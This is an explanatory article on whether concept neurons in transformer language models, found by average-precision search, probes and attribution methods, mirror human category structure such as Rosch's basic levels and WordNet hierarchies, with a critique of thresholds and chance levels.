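# Concept neurons in language models and their match with human conceptual structure

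## Neurons, concepts and human taxonomies

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It contains many thousands of small computing units called neurons, and some of them output a higher number when the text is about a particular thing, such as dogs. Interpretability researchers, who study how these networks work internally, have looked for such concept neurons for years. Some of them now use the neurons to compare models with people, by testing whether two concepts share more neurons when people put them in the same category.

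In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) sorted everyday words into ten domains, such as "animal" for "dog" and "cat" and "clothes" for "jacket". For each word, they identified the neurons that respond to it in Pythia, a family of open models, and then measured how much these sets of neurons overlap for each pair of words. Words from the same domain tended to share more neurons. The Apple group later revised the paper as *ExpertLens* (2026).

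Their measure is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. In a simplified example, with smaller sets than real ones, neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 respond to "dog", neurons 1, 2, 5 and 6 to "cat", and neurons 7, 8 and 9 to "jacket". "Dog" and "cat" share two of their six neurons, an overlap of one third, while "dog" and "jacket" have an overlap of zero.

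### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2 large, a model from 2019 that turns up often in this literature, the list has 1,280 entries. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can differ after "river" and after "savings". It also has an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward network"), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old content in the sum. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes this as

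$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the contribution of attention and $f_i^l$ that of the MLP block. The running sum goes by the name of residual stream. From its final state the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

The neurons in the strict sense sit in the middle of the MLP block. For an incoming vector $x$, neuron $j$ computes one number, its activation, and the block adds up what all its neurons contribute:

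$$a_j = g(x \cdot w_j), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $w_j$ and $v_j$ are vectors fixed by training, and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. A neuron compares the incoming vector with $w_j$ and adds $v_j$ to the residual stream in proportion to the result. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Many recent models compute the activation by multiplying two such comparisons, but they still add $v_j$ in the same way.

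The function $g$ gives a mathematical reason to look at single neurons. Without it, one could rotate the axes of the hidden space, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same computation, so no axis would be special. Because $g$ acts on each number separately, it breaks this symmetry. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) concludes only that this makes single neurons more likely to mean something on their own.

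Researchers define "neuron" differently. Feldhus and Kopf (*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, 2025) reserve the word for the hidden units of the MLP block, whereas Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, 2021) apply it to any single dimension of any component's output. Fedzechkina and colleagues use a method from Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (*Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, 2020), who also use a broad definition. In GPT-2 large, Suau and colleagues examined 414,720 units from attention and MLP layers, of which 184,320 belong to the hidden part of the MLP blocks. The symmetry argument covers only these hidden units. Consistent with that argument, they found near-perfect detectors for more than ten times as many concepts in the hidden layers as in the layers that write back to the residual stream, although the hidden layers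 also have four times as many units.

### Directions and sparse autoencoder features

A concept may correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of neuron activations, rather than to a single neuron. For example, a direction could be 0.6 times the activation of one neuron plus 0.8 times that of another. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. *Physics Steering* (2025) states the linear representation hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations.

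Encoding concepts as directions is attractive because it could let a model represent more concepts than it has neurons. A space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 axes at right angles to one another, but it has vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles. A model could use these for additional concepts, though the concepts would interfere with one another somewhat. Researchers call this superposition. Each neuron would then help represent many concepts and respond to several unrelated things, which makes it polysemantic. Feldhus and Kopf give this as the reason individual neurons do not typically correspond to clean concepts.

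A researcher normally finds a direction for "dog" from labelled examples, for instance by subtracting the average activations on other sentences from the average on sentences about dogs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that needs no labels and learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, and the researcher finds out only afterwards what makes it active. The features describe the second network's reconstruction of the activations, which may leave out some of what the original model represents.

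For these reasons, much of the field moved from neurons to directions and features, but in 2026 some of it returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so describing the model's computation takes no more neurons than features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons in one large open model have either a single role or one that far outweighs the rest, though some are polysemantic. This dispute matters for studies of overlap. A neuron in the sets of both "dog" and "cat" is evidence about categories only if it responds to something the two animals have in common, and not to two unrelated patterns that happen to share a unit.

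### What an activation can show

A neuron *predicts* the concept "dog" if its activation is enough to tell sentences about dogs from other sentences better than chance. Suau and colleagues call it an expert neuron if its performance on this task exceeds a chosen threshold. This test measures correlation, so a neuron that responds to leashes, or to pets in general, could also pass it. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish such methods from causal ones, because a neuron can carry information about a concept without affecting the model's performance.

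Researchers can test whether a neuron affects what a model writes by changing its activation and reading the output. Suau and colleagues forced on the best "bird" neurons in GPT-2 large while the model continued the words "Once upon a time". With 40 neurons forced on, the sample text was about treasure and a horse. With 60 it mentioned house sparrows, and with 200 it degenerated into repeating the word "bird". These are single samples, but they make it hard to argue that the neurons have no effect on the output. They don't show how much any one neuron contributes, or whether the model relies on the same neurons without intervention.

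Fedzechkina and colleagues did not activate the neurons that two concepts share. They explain that the outcome depends on how many neurons are forced on, and that they had no clear expectation of what the resulting text should look like. Their finding about "dog" and "cat" is therefore about prediction, even where they write of neurons "responsible for" a concept.

The claim that a concept is *stored* in certain neurons and nowhere else is much stronger. It requires that removing those neurons would remove the concept, and that no other part of the model could supply it. The limited evidence available suggests otherwise. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. This finding is about facts rather than concepts, but the architecture gives reason to expect something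 similar for both. All neurons add their output to the same running sum, which later layers read. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) points out that this makes it harder to attribute later behaviour to any one neuron.

### How people sort things, and how WordNet does

Much of the modern research on human categories goes back to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose essay *Principles of Categorization* (1978) drew together a decade of experiments. Rosch described categories along two dimensions. The vertical one is inclusiveness, so "furniture" includes "chair", which includes "kitchen chair". In a 1976 study by Rosch and colleagues, people listed few attributes for furniture, many for chairs, and hardly any more for kitchen chairs. People also tend to name pictures at this middle level, which Rosch called the basic level. Finding the basic level requires experiments.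 The researchers had expected "maple" and "trout" to be basic for their American participants, but the results pointed to "tree" and "fish".

The horizontal dimension concerns differences among members of the same category. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they agree faster that a robin is a bird. This effect, called typicality, is hard to reconcile with the older view that each category has a definition that a thing either meets or doesn't.

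Rosch's terms can mislead readers of the neuron studies. Rosch would call "dog" a basic category and "collie" a subordinate one, but Fedzechkina and colleagues use the terms relatively, so "dog" is subordinate to "animal" only because it is narrower.

WordNet offers another kind of standard. It is a database of English words that George Miller and colleagues built at Princeton University, and its units are meanings. Words that share a meaning form a synset, and a word with several meanings, or senses, belongs to several synsets. Georgiev and Georgiev (2025), in *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking*, give the example of the noun "horse", which has five senses, including the animal, the gymnastic apparatus and the chess piece. Each synset has a short definition, which is often needed because few people would guess from the pair "horse, knight" alone that it refers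 to the chess piece.

WordNet links noun synsets by the relation "an X is a kind of Y", where Y is the hypernym and X the hyponym. An owl is a kind of bird, a bird is a kind of animal, and an animal is a kind of organism. WordNet has further steps in between, such as "bird of prey" and "vertebrate", and every chain ends at the synset "entity". "Dog" and "cat" share the hypernym "carnivore", whereas "dog" and "jacket" share only much broader ones, such as "physical object". For version 3.1, Georgiev and Georgiev count 82,192 noun meanings and 84,505 links between them. A strict tree would have one link fewer than it has meanings. The roughly 2,300 extra links arise because some synsets have more than one hypernym. "Dog", for example, falls under both "canine" and "domestic animal".

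WordNet doesn't represent typicality or a basic level of categorization. It lists penguins and robins alike as birds, and it treats "vertebrate" and "bird" as the same kind of category, though hardly anyone who saw an owl would call it a "vertebrate". A model's concepts could therefore match WordNet's taxonomy but not human psychology, or the reverse. Fedzechkina and colleagues took definitions from WordNet but compiled their category lists by hand because they found its hierarchy often unintuitive.

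### What "mirrors" can mean

In the weakest sense, neurons could mirror human concepts if concepts that people judge similar have neuron sets that overlap a good deal. A correlation over many pairs of concepts measures this agreement, but it can be high even if the neuron sets don't form categories. Suau and colleagues looked for the concepts whose neurons overlap most with those of "chair" in the sense of a seat. In RoBERTa large, another transformer, these included "table" (0.458) and "bed" (0.361), but also "cup" (0.341) and "floor" (0.328). A floor is not furniture, but it is related to chairs because the two turn up in the same rooms and the same sentences.

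A stronger reading is that someone who knew only the overlaps could sort the words into the same groups people use, with "dog", "cat" and "horse" in one group and "jacket", "shirt" and "sock" in another. How much this proves depends on which words are tested. "Horse" is strongly associated with "saddle", so including words like "saddle" and "leash" would show whether the groups follow kinds of things or the situations in which they occur.

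Nesting is a stricter requirement still, because groups must sit inside larger groups. Dogs and cats belong among the mammals, mammals and birds among the animals, and all of these are separate from clothes. A list with one broad word and a few narrower ones can test only one step of this hierarchy. Rosch's results would also predict that two breeds of dog share many more neurons than "dog" and "cat" do, because members of a basic category have many attributes in common and members of a broader one have few.

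The most demanding sense includes the direction of inclusion. Every dog is an animal, but not every animal is a dog. Jaccard overlap cannot express this because it is the same whichever concept comes first. If neurons 1 and 2 in the invented example respond to "animal", the overlap with "dog" is two out of four in either order. A one-sided count shows the difference, since all of the "animal" neurons respond to "dog" but only half of the "dog" neurons respond to "animal". Here the "dog" set contains the "animal" set, the reverse of how the categories nest, because a dog has the general traits of animals and further traits of its own. In another possible model, sentences about animals could activate the neurons for dogs, cats and horses, making the "animal" set the larger one. Both arrangements are compatible with the fact that dogs are animals, so a researcher who wants to test for direction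 has to decide beforehand which one to expect.

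## Scoring every neuron as a detector of one concept

Fedzechkina and colleagues use a method from Suau and colleagues that treats every neuron as a detector for a concept and scores it on labelled sentences. Earlier researchers had usually trained a small classifier on a layer's activations to find out what the layer represents. Suau and colleagues trained no classifier, so a high score reflects what one neuron does rather than what a classifier learned by combining many.

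The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a positive set of sentences that contain the concept and a negative set of sentences that don't.
2. Run the model on every sentence and record each neuron's activation at every token.
3. Keep only the neuron's highest activation in each sentence, which leaves one number per neuron and sentence.
4. For each neuron, sort the sentences from the highest number to the lowest and compute the average precision (AP), which is high if the positive sentences come first.
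5. Keep the neurons whose AP exceeds a chosen threshold as the concept's expert neurons.

Taking the maximum makes sentences of different lengths roughly comparable, although a longer sentence gives a neuron more chances to reach a high value. A neuron that fires once, on the word "dog", gets the same value as one that stays equally active throughout the sentence. A neuron that marks dogs with strongly negative activations will usually score no better than chance, because its maximum falls on some other word.

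The search takes little compute because it needs only a single pass over the sentences. On eight GPUs, Fedzechkina and colleagues needed about 8 seconds per concept for the smallest Pythia model they studied (70 million parameters) and 136 seconds for the largest (12 billion).

### Average precision and its chance level

Take one neuron and eight sentences, three about dogs (P) and five about other things (N). Suppose that the neuron's activations put them in the order P N P N N P N N. At each P, the precision is the share of positives among the sentences up to that point: 1/1 at the first place, 2/3 at the third and 3/6 at the sixth. AP is the mean of these values:

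$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{6}\right) \approx 0.72$$

In general, for $R$ positive sentences, with the $i$-th of them at place $r_i$,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

This is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the share of positives found so far. A neuron that ranks all the positives first scores 1. The score depends only on this order, so neurons with very different ranges of activation can be compared.

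The chance level of AP, its average over random orders, is close to the share of positive sentences when the list is long. With the 400 positives and 1,000 negatives that Fedzechkina and colleagues use, the share is 0.286 and the chance level is 0.289. The gap is larger for the eight sentences here. Their share of positives is 3/8, or 0.375, but AP averages 0.53 across all 56 possible orders, because a positive that lands in first place by luck raises the score a lot.

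The area under the ROC curve, a more familiar score, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive sentence ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. In the example it is 11/15, or 0.73. Its chance level is 0.5 whatever the mix of sentences. Fedzechkina and colleagues set their lowest threshold at an AP of 0.5, and in their appendix they treat that value as the line between positive and negative association with the concept. That would be correct for the area under the ROC curve, but for AP with their sentences the line is near 0.29. A neuron with an AP of 0.4 is therefore left out of the "dog" set even though it is clearly more active on dog sentences than on others.

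The appendix also compares concepts using the raw AP scores of all neurons instead of sets, and finds about the same agreement with human judgments. Based on this result and the reading above, it concludes that the size of a neuron's score matters little and that only the direction of its association counts. But a cut at 0.5 doesn't separate the two directions, because it groups many weakly positive neurons with the negative ones. This doesn't affect the agreement figures.

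In their 2020 study, Suau and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 positive sentences per concept, and the same range of negative ones, depending on what their source offered. Because the chance level depends on the mix of sentences, it could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91, so the same threshold can be much harder to reach for one concept than for another. Fedzechkina and colleagues avoid this by using 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences for every concept.

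### Expert neurons in the 2020 models

Suau and colleagues took their sentences from OneSec, a dataset that labels one keyword per sentence with its WordNet sense, and built 1,641 concepts from it. For 1,344 of these, the negative sentences don't contain the keyword, so a neuron that detects only the word "chair" can get a perfect score. The other 297 are harder because the negative sentences use the same word in another sense. They tested ten models with 66 to 774 million parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

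In RoBERTa large, almost all of the easier concepts had at least one neuron with an AP above 0.90. At a threshold of 0.95, the median concept had 7 expert neurons out of the 221,184 units examined, and most concepts had fewer than 50. These counts show that few neurons are near-perfect detectors of any given concept. They don't establish Suau and colleagues' stronger conclusion that transformers dedicate very specific groups of neurons to different concepts, because the procedure scores each concept separately and the same neuron could pass the threshold for "chair", "table" and a dozen other words.

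The researchers used a different rule to measure the overlap between concepts, taking the top 1% of units for each concept. In RoBERTa large that is about 2,212 units, roughly 300 times the median number that pass the 0.95 threshold. For a typical concept, then, most of the units in an overlap such as the one between "chair" and "table" would not pass that threshold.

In GPT-2 large, the hidden MLP layers had near-perfect detectors for about 3.5 times as many concepts as the attention layers that prepare the exchange of information between positions, despite having only a third more units. The model's early layers also had such detectors for more of the easier concepts than its late layers did. This decline with depth was smaller in RoBERTa large.

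### The reported link with model quality

Suau and colleagues also proposed using the method to rank models. They counted a concept as acquired if at least one neuron exceeded the threshold, and compared the share of acquired concepts with each model's published results on GLUE and SQuAD, two then-standard benchmarks of language understanding. In a straight-line fit, the share of acquired concepts accounted for 83.3% of the variation in results, averaged over the tasks ($r^2 = 0.833$), while model size accounted for 40.8% ($r^2 = 0.408$).

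This average covers only five of the ten models, and only four for some tasks, because the others had no published results that the study could use. None of the five is a GPT-2 model.

| Model | Concepts acquired | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1.89% | 78.3 |
| DistilBERT | 4.02% | 76.8 |
| BERT large | 7.19% | 80.5 |
| XLM | 8.59% | 83.1 |
| RoBERTa large | 12.92% | 88.5 |

For the overall GLUE score, these five points give an $r^2$ of 0.89. Without RoBERTa large, it drops to 0.72, and two unrelated quantities measured on four models would correlate at least that strongly about 15% of the time. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT base, has twice as many acquired concepts but a lower GLUE score.

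The choice of threshold weakens the figure further. Suau and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.997 for the easier concepts and 0.985 for the harder ones because these gave the highest correlation with the benchmarks. They checked this choice by splitting the tasks at random into two groups, and got nearly the same thresholds from both. But the same few models appear in both groups, and models that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, so the check gives little idea of how the method would rank a new model. A threshold of 0.997 is also so strict that a neuron fails if it ranks one negative sentence first and everything else perfectly, even with 1,000 positive sentences. They say the labels in OneSec contain errors, so some neurons may have failed because of a single wrong label.

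The results for all ten models give some evidence that the measure reflects more than model size. GPT-2 medium, BERT large and RoBERTa large have the same number of layers and units, but at 0.997 they acquired 49, 101 and 197 of the easier concepts. The differences must come from how the models were built and trained. Five benchmark results are too few to show whether these differences reflect quality in general.

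### What a low or a high threshold selects

An AP of 0.5 is well above chance in the Pythia study, but it is a lenient threshold for calling a neuron a detector. A neuron would score 0.5 if it ranked 600 of the 1,000 negative sentences below all the positives and mixed the other 400 evenly with them. Half of the sentences in the mixed part of the ranking would then have nothing to do with dogs. For an AP of 0.9, only about 44 negatives could be mixed in.

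A neuron that responds to leashes can also count as an expert neuron for dogs. Suppose that a quarter of the dog sentences and no others mention a leash, and that the neuron ranks all the remaining sentences in random order. Its AP for "dog" is about 0.54, which is high enough to qualify. To reach 0.9, slightly more than four fifths of the dog sentences would have to mention a leash. Few things other than the word "dog" appear that regularly in sentences about dogs.

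Expert neurons also appear in different parts of the network at the two ends of the scale. At 0.5, Fedzechkina and colleagues found more expert neurons in Pythia's MLP layers than in its attention layers. In the two smaller models, this remained true after they corrected for the number of neurons in each kind of layer. The number of expert neurons in the MLP layers generally rose with depth, while the attention layers had many in the deep layers and also in the first. At 0.9, they found more expert neurons in early layers, as in the 2020 study.

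Fedzechkina and colleagues connect the deep layers with earlier research that places higher-level meaning there. The reversal at 0.9 fits that account if the strictest detectors are mostly word detectors. A word's identity is available from the first layer, whereas a sentence's topic depends on other words, whose influence builds up through the attention layers. Testing this would require looking at the tokens on which the neurons reach their maximum, which the paper doesn't report. The main comparison with human judgments uses the sets at 0.5, so it depends largely on weak detectors in the later layers.

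A high threshold can also leave a concept with no neurons. The score rates each neuron separately, so it can miss a concept that several mediocre neurons represent jointly. Suau and colleagues suggested that this may happen with the harder concepts, which require distinguishing two senses of the same word, but they didn't test combinations of neurons.

### Model size and training

Fedzechkina and colleagues ran the search on Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Larger models had more expert neurons per concept, even as a share of all neurons in the model. As they raised the threshold, the sets of expert neurons shrank in all three models, fastest in the smallest. Many pairs of concepts in that model then shared no expert neurons, even when the concepts were similar. Differences between models at a high threshold therefore partly reflect how many expert neurons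 remain in each.

The paper suggests that more specialized neurons may help larger models perform better, but its benchmark figures only weakly support this. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 0.27 for the smallest model, 0.28 for the middle one and 0.32 for the largest, so the first increase in size added expert neurons but barely improved accuracy.

Pythia's developers published copies of each model from many points in its training, called checkpoints, so researchers can see when the sets form. Fedzechkina and colleagues used seven checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000, and measured how much each concept's set overlapped with its set at the next checkpoint. The overlap was low in all three models before step 36,000. It then rose, even though the later checkpoints are much further apart (71,000 steps between the last two, compared with 3,000 between the third and fourth). Sets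 at higher thresholds took longer to settle.

They take the low overlap early on as a sign that the models had not yet acquired knowledge of meaning. But other results in the same paper count against this, because by step 4,000 the division of expert neurons between MLP and attention layers had stabilized and the category patterns were already recognizable. It seems more likely that the models already represented a good deal about the concepts by then, while the particular neurons that passed the threshold kept changing. If so, a list of "dog" neurons describes only one checkpoint, though the relations between such lists may last longer than the particular neurons in them.

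How quickly neurons settle may also depend on the architecture. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) scores neurons in a different way, by how much they contribute to a model's answers about facts. In OLMo-7B, which like Pythia uses all its parameters for every token, the most important neurons kept changing during training. They remained stable in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. (The "experts" in that name are whole sub-networks and have nothing to do with expert neurons.)

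### Searching without held-out sentences

A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some that score well by chance. Suau and colleagues expected certain units to do well on particular concepts "given the large search space". In the eight-sentence example, one of the 56 possible orders is perfect, so if all 414,720 units of GPT-2 large sorted the sentences at random, about 7,400 of them would score an AP of 1.

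The usual safeguard is to choose the neurons using some of the sentences, then score them again on others that weren't used to choose them. Neither Suau and colleagues (2020) nor Fedzechkina and colleagues (2025) did this.

Pure luck is still an unlikely explanation for the Pythia results. With 400 positives and 1,000 negatives, the AP of a random order has a mean of 0.289 and a standard deviation of about 0.012. A threshold of 0.5 is more than 17 standard deviations above that mean, and even the best of a million random orders would stay far below it. Chance matters only for neurons whose true score is close to the threshold, because these can pass with one sample of sentences and fail with the next. In a pilot study on GPT-2, Fedzechkina and colleagues repeated the search with eight different samples, and the resulting sets of neurons had an overlap of about 0.8. Neurons found by accident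 would not overlap this much, though a noticeable part of each set still depends on the sample.

A systematic difference between the two sets of sentences is harder to rule out. If the dog sentences are longer than the others, or mention gardens more often, a neuron that responds to length or to gardens will score well as a dog detector in every sample. Held-out sentences from the same source would have the same bias, so testing on them wouldn't reveal the problem.

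The first Pythia checkpoint suggests that such neurons exist. After a single training step the weights are still almost random, and the network can hardly have learned what colours are. Yet in the largest model at least 83 units scored above 0.5 for all four of "red", "blue", "green" and "black". Fedzechkina and colleagues don't state this number, but they report that 1.20% of the units shared by the four words also scored above 0.5 for "colour", and 83 is the smallest number of units that could give this percentage. If the units had been responding to colour, many more of them should have scored above 0.5 for "colour" too. They were probably responding to some other property shared by the four sets of sentences, such as their length or a few frequent words.

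Two additions to the procedure would help separate these cases. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would show how many neurons pass without any learning, and the first checkpoint nearly provides this comparison. Scoring the selected neurons on sentences from an unrelated source would filter out those that depend on the habits of one source. For example, neurons selected using sentences that another language model wrote on request could be scored on newspaper text.

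## Other ways to find concept neurons, and neurons with several meanings

The AP score measures how well a single neuron's activation sorts sentences. Other methods use a classifier to pick a group of neurons, or look for the neurons that most change what the model writes. These methods often produce quite different lists of neurons for the same concept.

### Letting a classifier choose

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation of each neuron $j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results. Dalvi and colleagues, in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), ranked neurons by the size of these weights. They trained the probe by minimizing

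$$-\sum_t \log P_w(c_t \mid a_t) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2$$

where $a_t$ holds the activations at token $t$ and $c_t$ is the token's correct label. The first term penalizes wrong predictions, and the other two penalize large weights.

The penalties influence the ranking. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal about dogs, the $\lambda_1$ penalty tends to keep the slightly better one and set the other's weight to zero, while the $\lambda_2$ penalty tends to divide the weight between them. The AP score would rate the two neurons about equally. A neuron can also get a large weight without responding to the concept. Suppose neuron 1 is active for dogs and for capital letters, and neuron 2 only for capital letters. Subtracting the second from the first gives a perfect dog detector, so a probe would give both neurons weights of the same size, although neuron 2 alone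 carries no information about dogs.

A sparse probe may use only $k$ neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained such probes for more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models. They looked for

$$\min_w L(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert_0 \le k$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and $\lVert w \rVert_0$ is the number of weights that aren't zero. Trying every combination takes too long, because even one layer of the smallest model has 2,048 neurons and therefore about 1.4 billion sets of three. The researchers first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For small $k$ they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among these. For larger $k$ they retrained the probe several times, each time with fewer neurons.

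A probe with three neurons can find a concept that the AP search misses because several neurons represent it jointly and none represents it well alone. The probe's success could mean that the model spreads "athlete" over neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, or that it has one neuron per kind of athlete. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to the names of particular kinds of athletes, but most of them turned out to respond to anything about the sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

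Sparse probes also tend to leave out redundant neurons, so they are a poor way to measure overlap between concepts. If a model has two equally good neurons for pets, the probe for "dog" might keep one and the probe for "cat" the other, and the two concepts would seem to share no neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues scored their probes on held-out text and looked separately at precision (the share of the neuron's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of the concept's occurrences that it detects). If the concept is dogs, a neuron for pets would have high recall but low precision, because it would detect nearly all the dogs but also many cats. A neuron for puppies would have high precision but low recall, because it would miss adult dogs. Average precision (AP) combines the two measures into one number, which hides this difference.

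### Measuring the effect on the output

Attribution methods start from the model's predictions. Dai and colleagues (2022) used gradients to find what they called knowledge neurons, which help a model complete a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is ...". For a neuron whose normal activation is $\bar a_j$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_j = \bar a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\text{answer} \mid a_j = \alpha \bar a_j)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

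The formula gradually raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up the resulting changes in the probability of the right answer. If nothing else changes, the total equals the probability with the neuron at its normal value minus the probability with it at zero. The score applies to one answer in one prompt, so a researcher looking for "dog" neurons must first decide which predictions count as about dogs.

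Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, developed a version for concepts and tried it on GPT-2 large. They took 2,000 sentences that express the concept, for instance hateful comments, and averaged the model's final-layer vectors over all of them. They fed this one average back into the model as if it were the vector of a word, switched off each neuron in turn, and measured the effect on a list $T$ of words typical of the concept:

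$$E_j = \sum_{t \in T} \left| \log P_{\text{without } j}(t) - \log P(t) \right|$$

Testing each of the 184,320 hidden neurons on each sentence would take about 369 million runs. Using an average reduces this to one run per neuron.

The shortcut has drawbacks. The first layer normally receives the vectors of single words, so it may respond to an average from the last layer in ways it never would to a sentence. Kavuri and colleagues also convert the altered layer's output directly into word probabilities, skipping the later layers. The score therefore includes a neuron's direct effect on the listed words but not its effect through later neurons. Because the score uses an absolute value, a neuron that suppresses hateful words counts as much as one that promotes them. The evidence on hate speech is also thin, since they tested switching off the top ten neurons on only ten sentences.

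### How far the lists agree

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares six methods that start from a concept. Three of them rank neurons by the weights of a linear probe, with different penalties. A fourth assumes that activations are normally distributed and adds neurons one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the prediction. The simplest takes the difference between a neuron's average activation on the concept's tokens and its average on all other tokens. The last computes the Jaccard overlap between the tokens on which a neuron is strongly active and the tokens that belong to the concept.

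The concepts were parts of speech, such as nouns, and the neurons were the 768 dimensions of each layer of BERT. The researchers took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from each method and calculated their average Jaccard overlap with those from the other methods. The right-hand column shows how many neurons two lists of 50 would share at each value.

| Method | Average overlap | Shared neurons out of 50 |
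|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.269 | 21 |
| Probe, both penalties | 0.258 | 21 |
| Probe, absolute values | 0.240 | 19 |
| Probe, squares | 0.177 | 15 |
| Token overlap | 0.156 | 13 |
| Bell curve | 0.086 | 8 |
| Random choice | 0.021 | 2 |

Any two of the six methods select far more of the same neurons than two random lists would, but a typical pair shares fewer than half. The abstract's figure of more than 60% shared neurons holds only for the closest pairs, such as the difference in averages and the probe with both penalties, which shared 66% in one comparison.

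Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a sign that a method is reliable. They acknowledge that similar methods could score higher than a better one because they agree with each other, which is a concern here because half of the methods are variants of the same probe. They also did not include the AP score, so the study does not show how much the "dog" neurons in Pythia depend on the choice of method. Parts of speech may also behave differently from concepts such as "dog".

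### Detecting a concept and using it

High accuracy is weak evidence that a method has found special neurons. When Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 randomly chosen dimensions of BERT, it recognized parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 98% for the best-chosen 100 and 50% for guessing. Information about word classes is evidently available almost everywhere in the layer.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) evaluated rankings of neurons separately from the classifiers that use them. They studied grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in nine languages, mainly in multilingual BERT, and combined a linear classifier and a Gaussian classifier with several rankings each. In some cases the Gaussian classifier did better with randomly ranked neurons than the linear classifier did with its own top-ranked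 neurons. The Gaussian classifier also learned arbitrary word labels well, so part of its accuracy came from memorization.

They then tested whether the model uses the neurons. Setting neurons to zero did little, and in many cases they could switch off about 400 of the 768 dimensions in an early layer without any change in the number of errors. It was much more effective to shift the neurons towards the values they usually have for another attribute:

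$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,(q_j(z') - q_j(z))$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is the average activation of neuron $j$ for words with the attribute $z$, such as feminine, and $q_j(z')$ is its average for words with the attribute $z'$, such as masculine. The factor $\alpha_j$ is larger for higher-ranked neurons. Shifting 50 neurons for gender in Spanish made 49% of the model's predictions wrong, and in 37% of all predictions the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero made only 1% of predictions wrong, and none of those errors were the right word in the wrong gender.

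The methods ranked differently on this test. The bell-curve method had chosen the best small sets for classification, but its neurons generally had the least effect on the output. The difference in averages had been mediocre for classification but was now usually the most effective. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to select neurons the model uses. However, their test favours this method because it ranks neurons by $q_j(z') - q_j(z)$, and the intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the same quantity. The method therefore picks the neurons that the intervention moves furthest. The results still show that the best neurons for detecting a concept need not be the ones the model uses, but a different method might do best with a different intervention.

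A neuron can detect a concept but have little effect on the output, either because later layers don't use it or because other neurons supply the same information. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only on French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the model's error (its loss) on French by 8% in the smallest Pythia model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in a model with about 524,000. The larger model probably had more neurons that could take over. A neuron can also make a word more likely without detecting the concept the word names. For example, some neurons that respond to the end of a sentence raise the probability of most capitalized words, including "Dog". An attribution method could list such a neuron under "dog", although it responds to full stops.

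### Neurons with several meanings

All of these methods can identify a neuron as a dog detector even if it also responds to something unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues met this problem when they searched for neurons that recognize compounds such as "social security" but not the two words apart. For each of 21 compounds, they found many neurons that separated the test cases almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to "prime factors" and "International Coven", among other things. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words that begin with "Schönhe".

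Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons that all respond to "social security" but otherwise have little in common. The sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from the rest of the text, because other phrases activated only one of the three neurons at a time. This is an example of superposition in a real model, since the combination of neurons represents the phrase better than any single neuron does.

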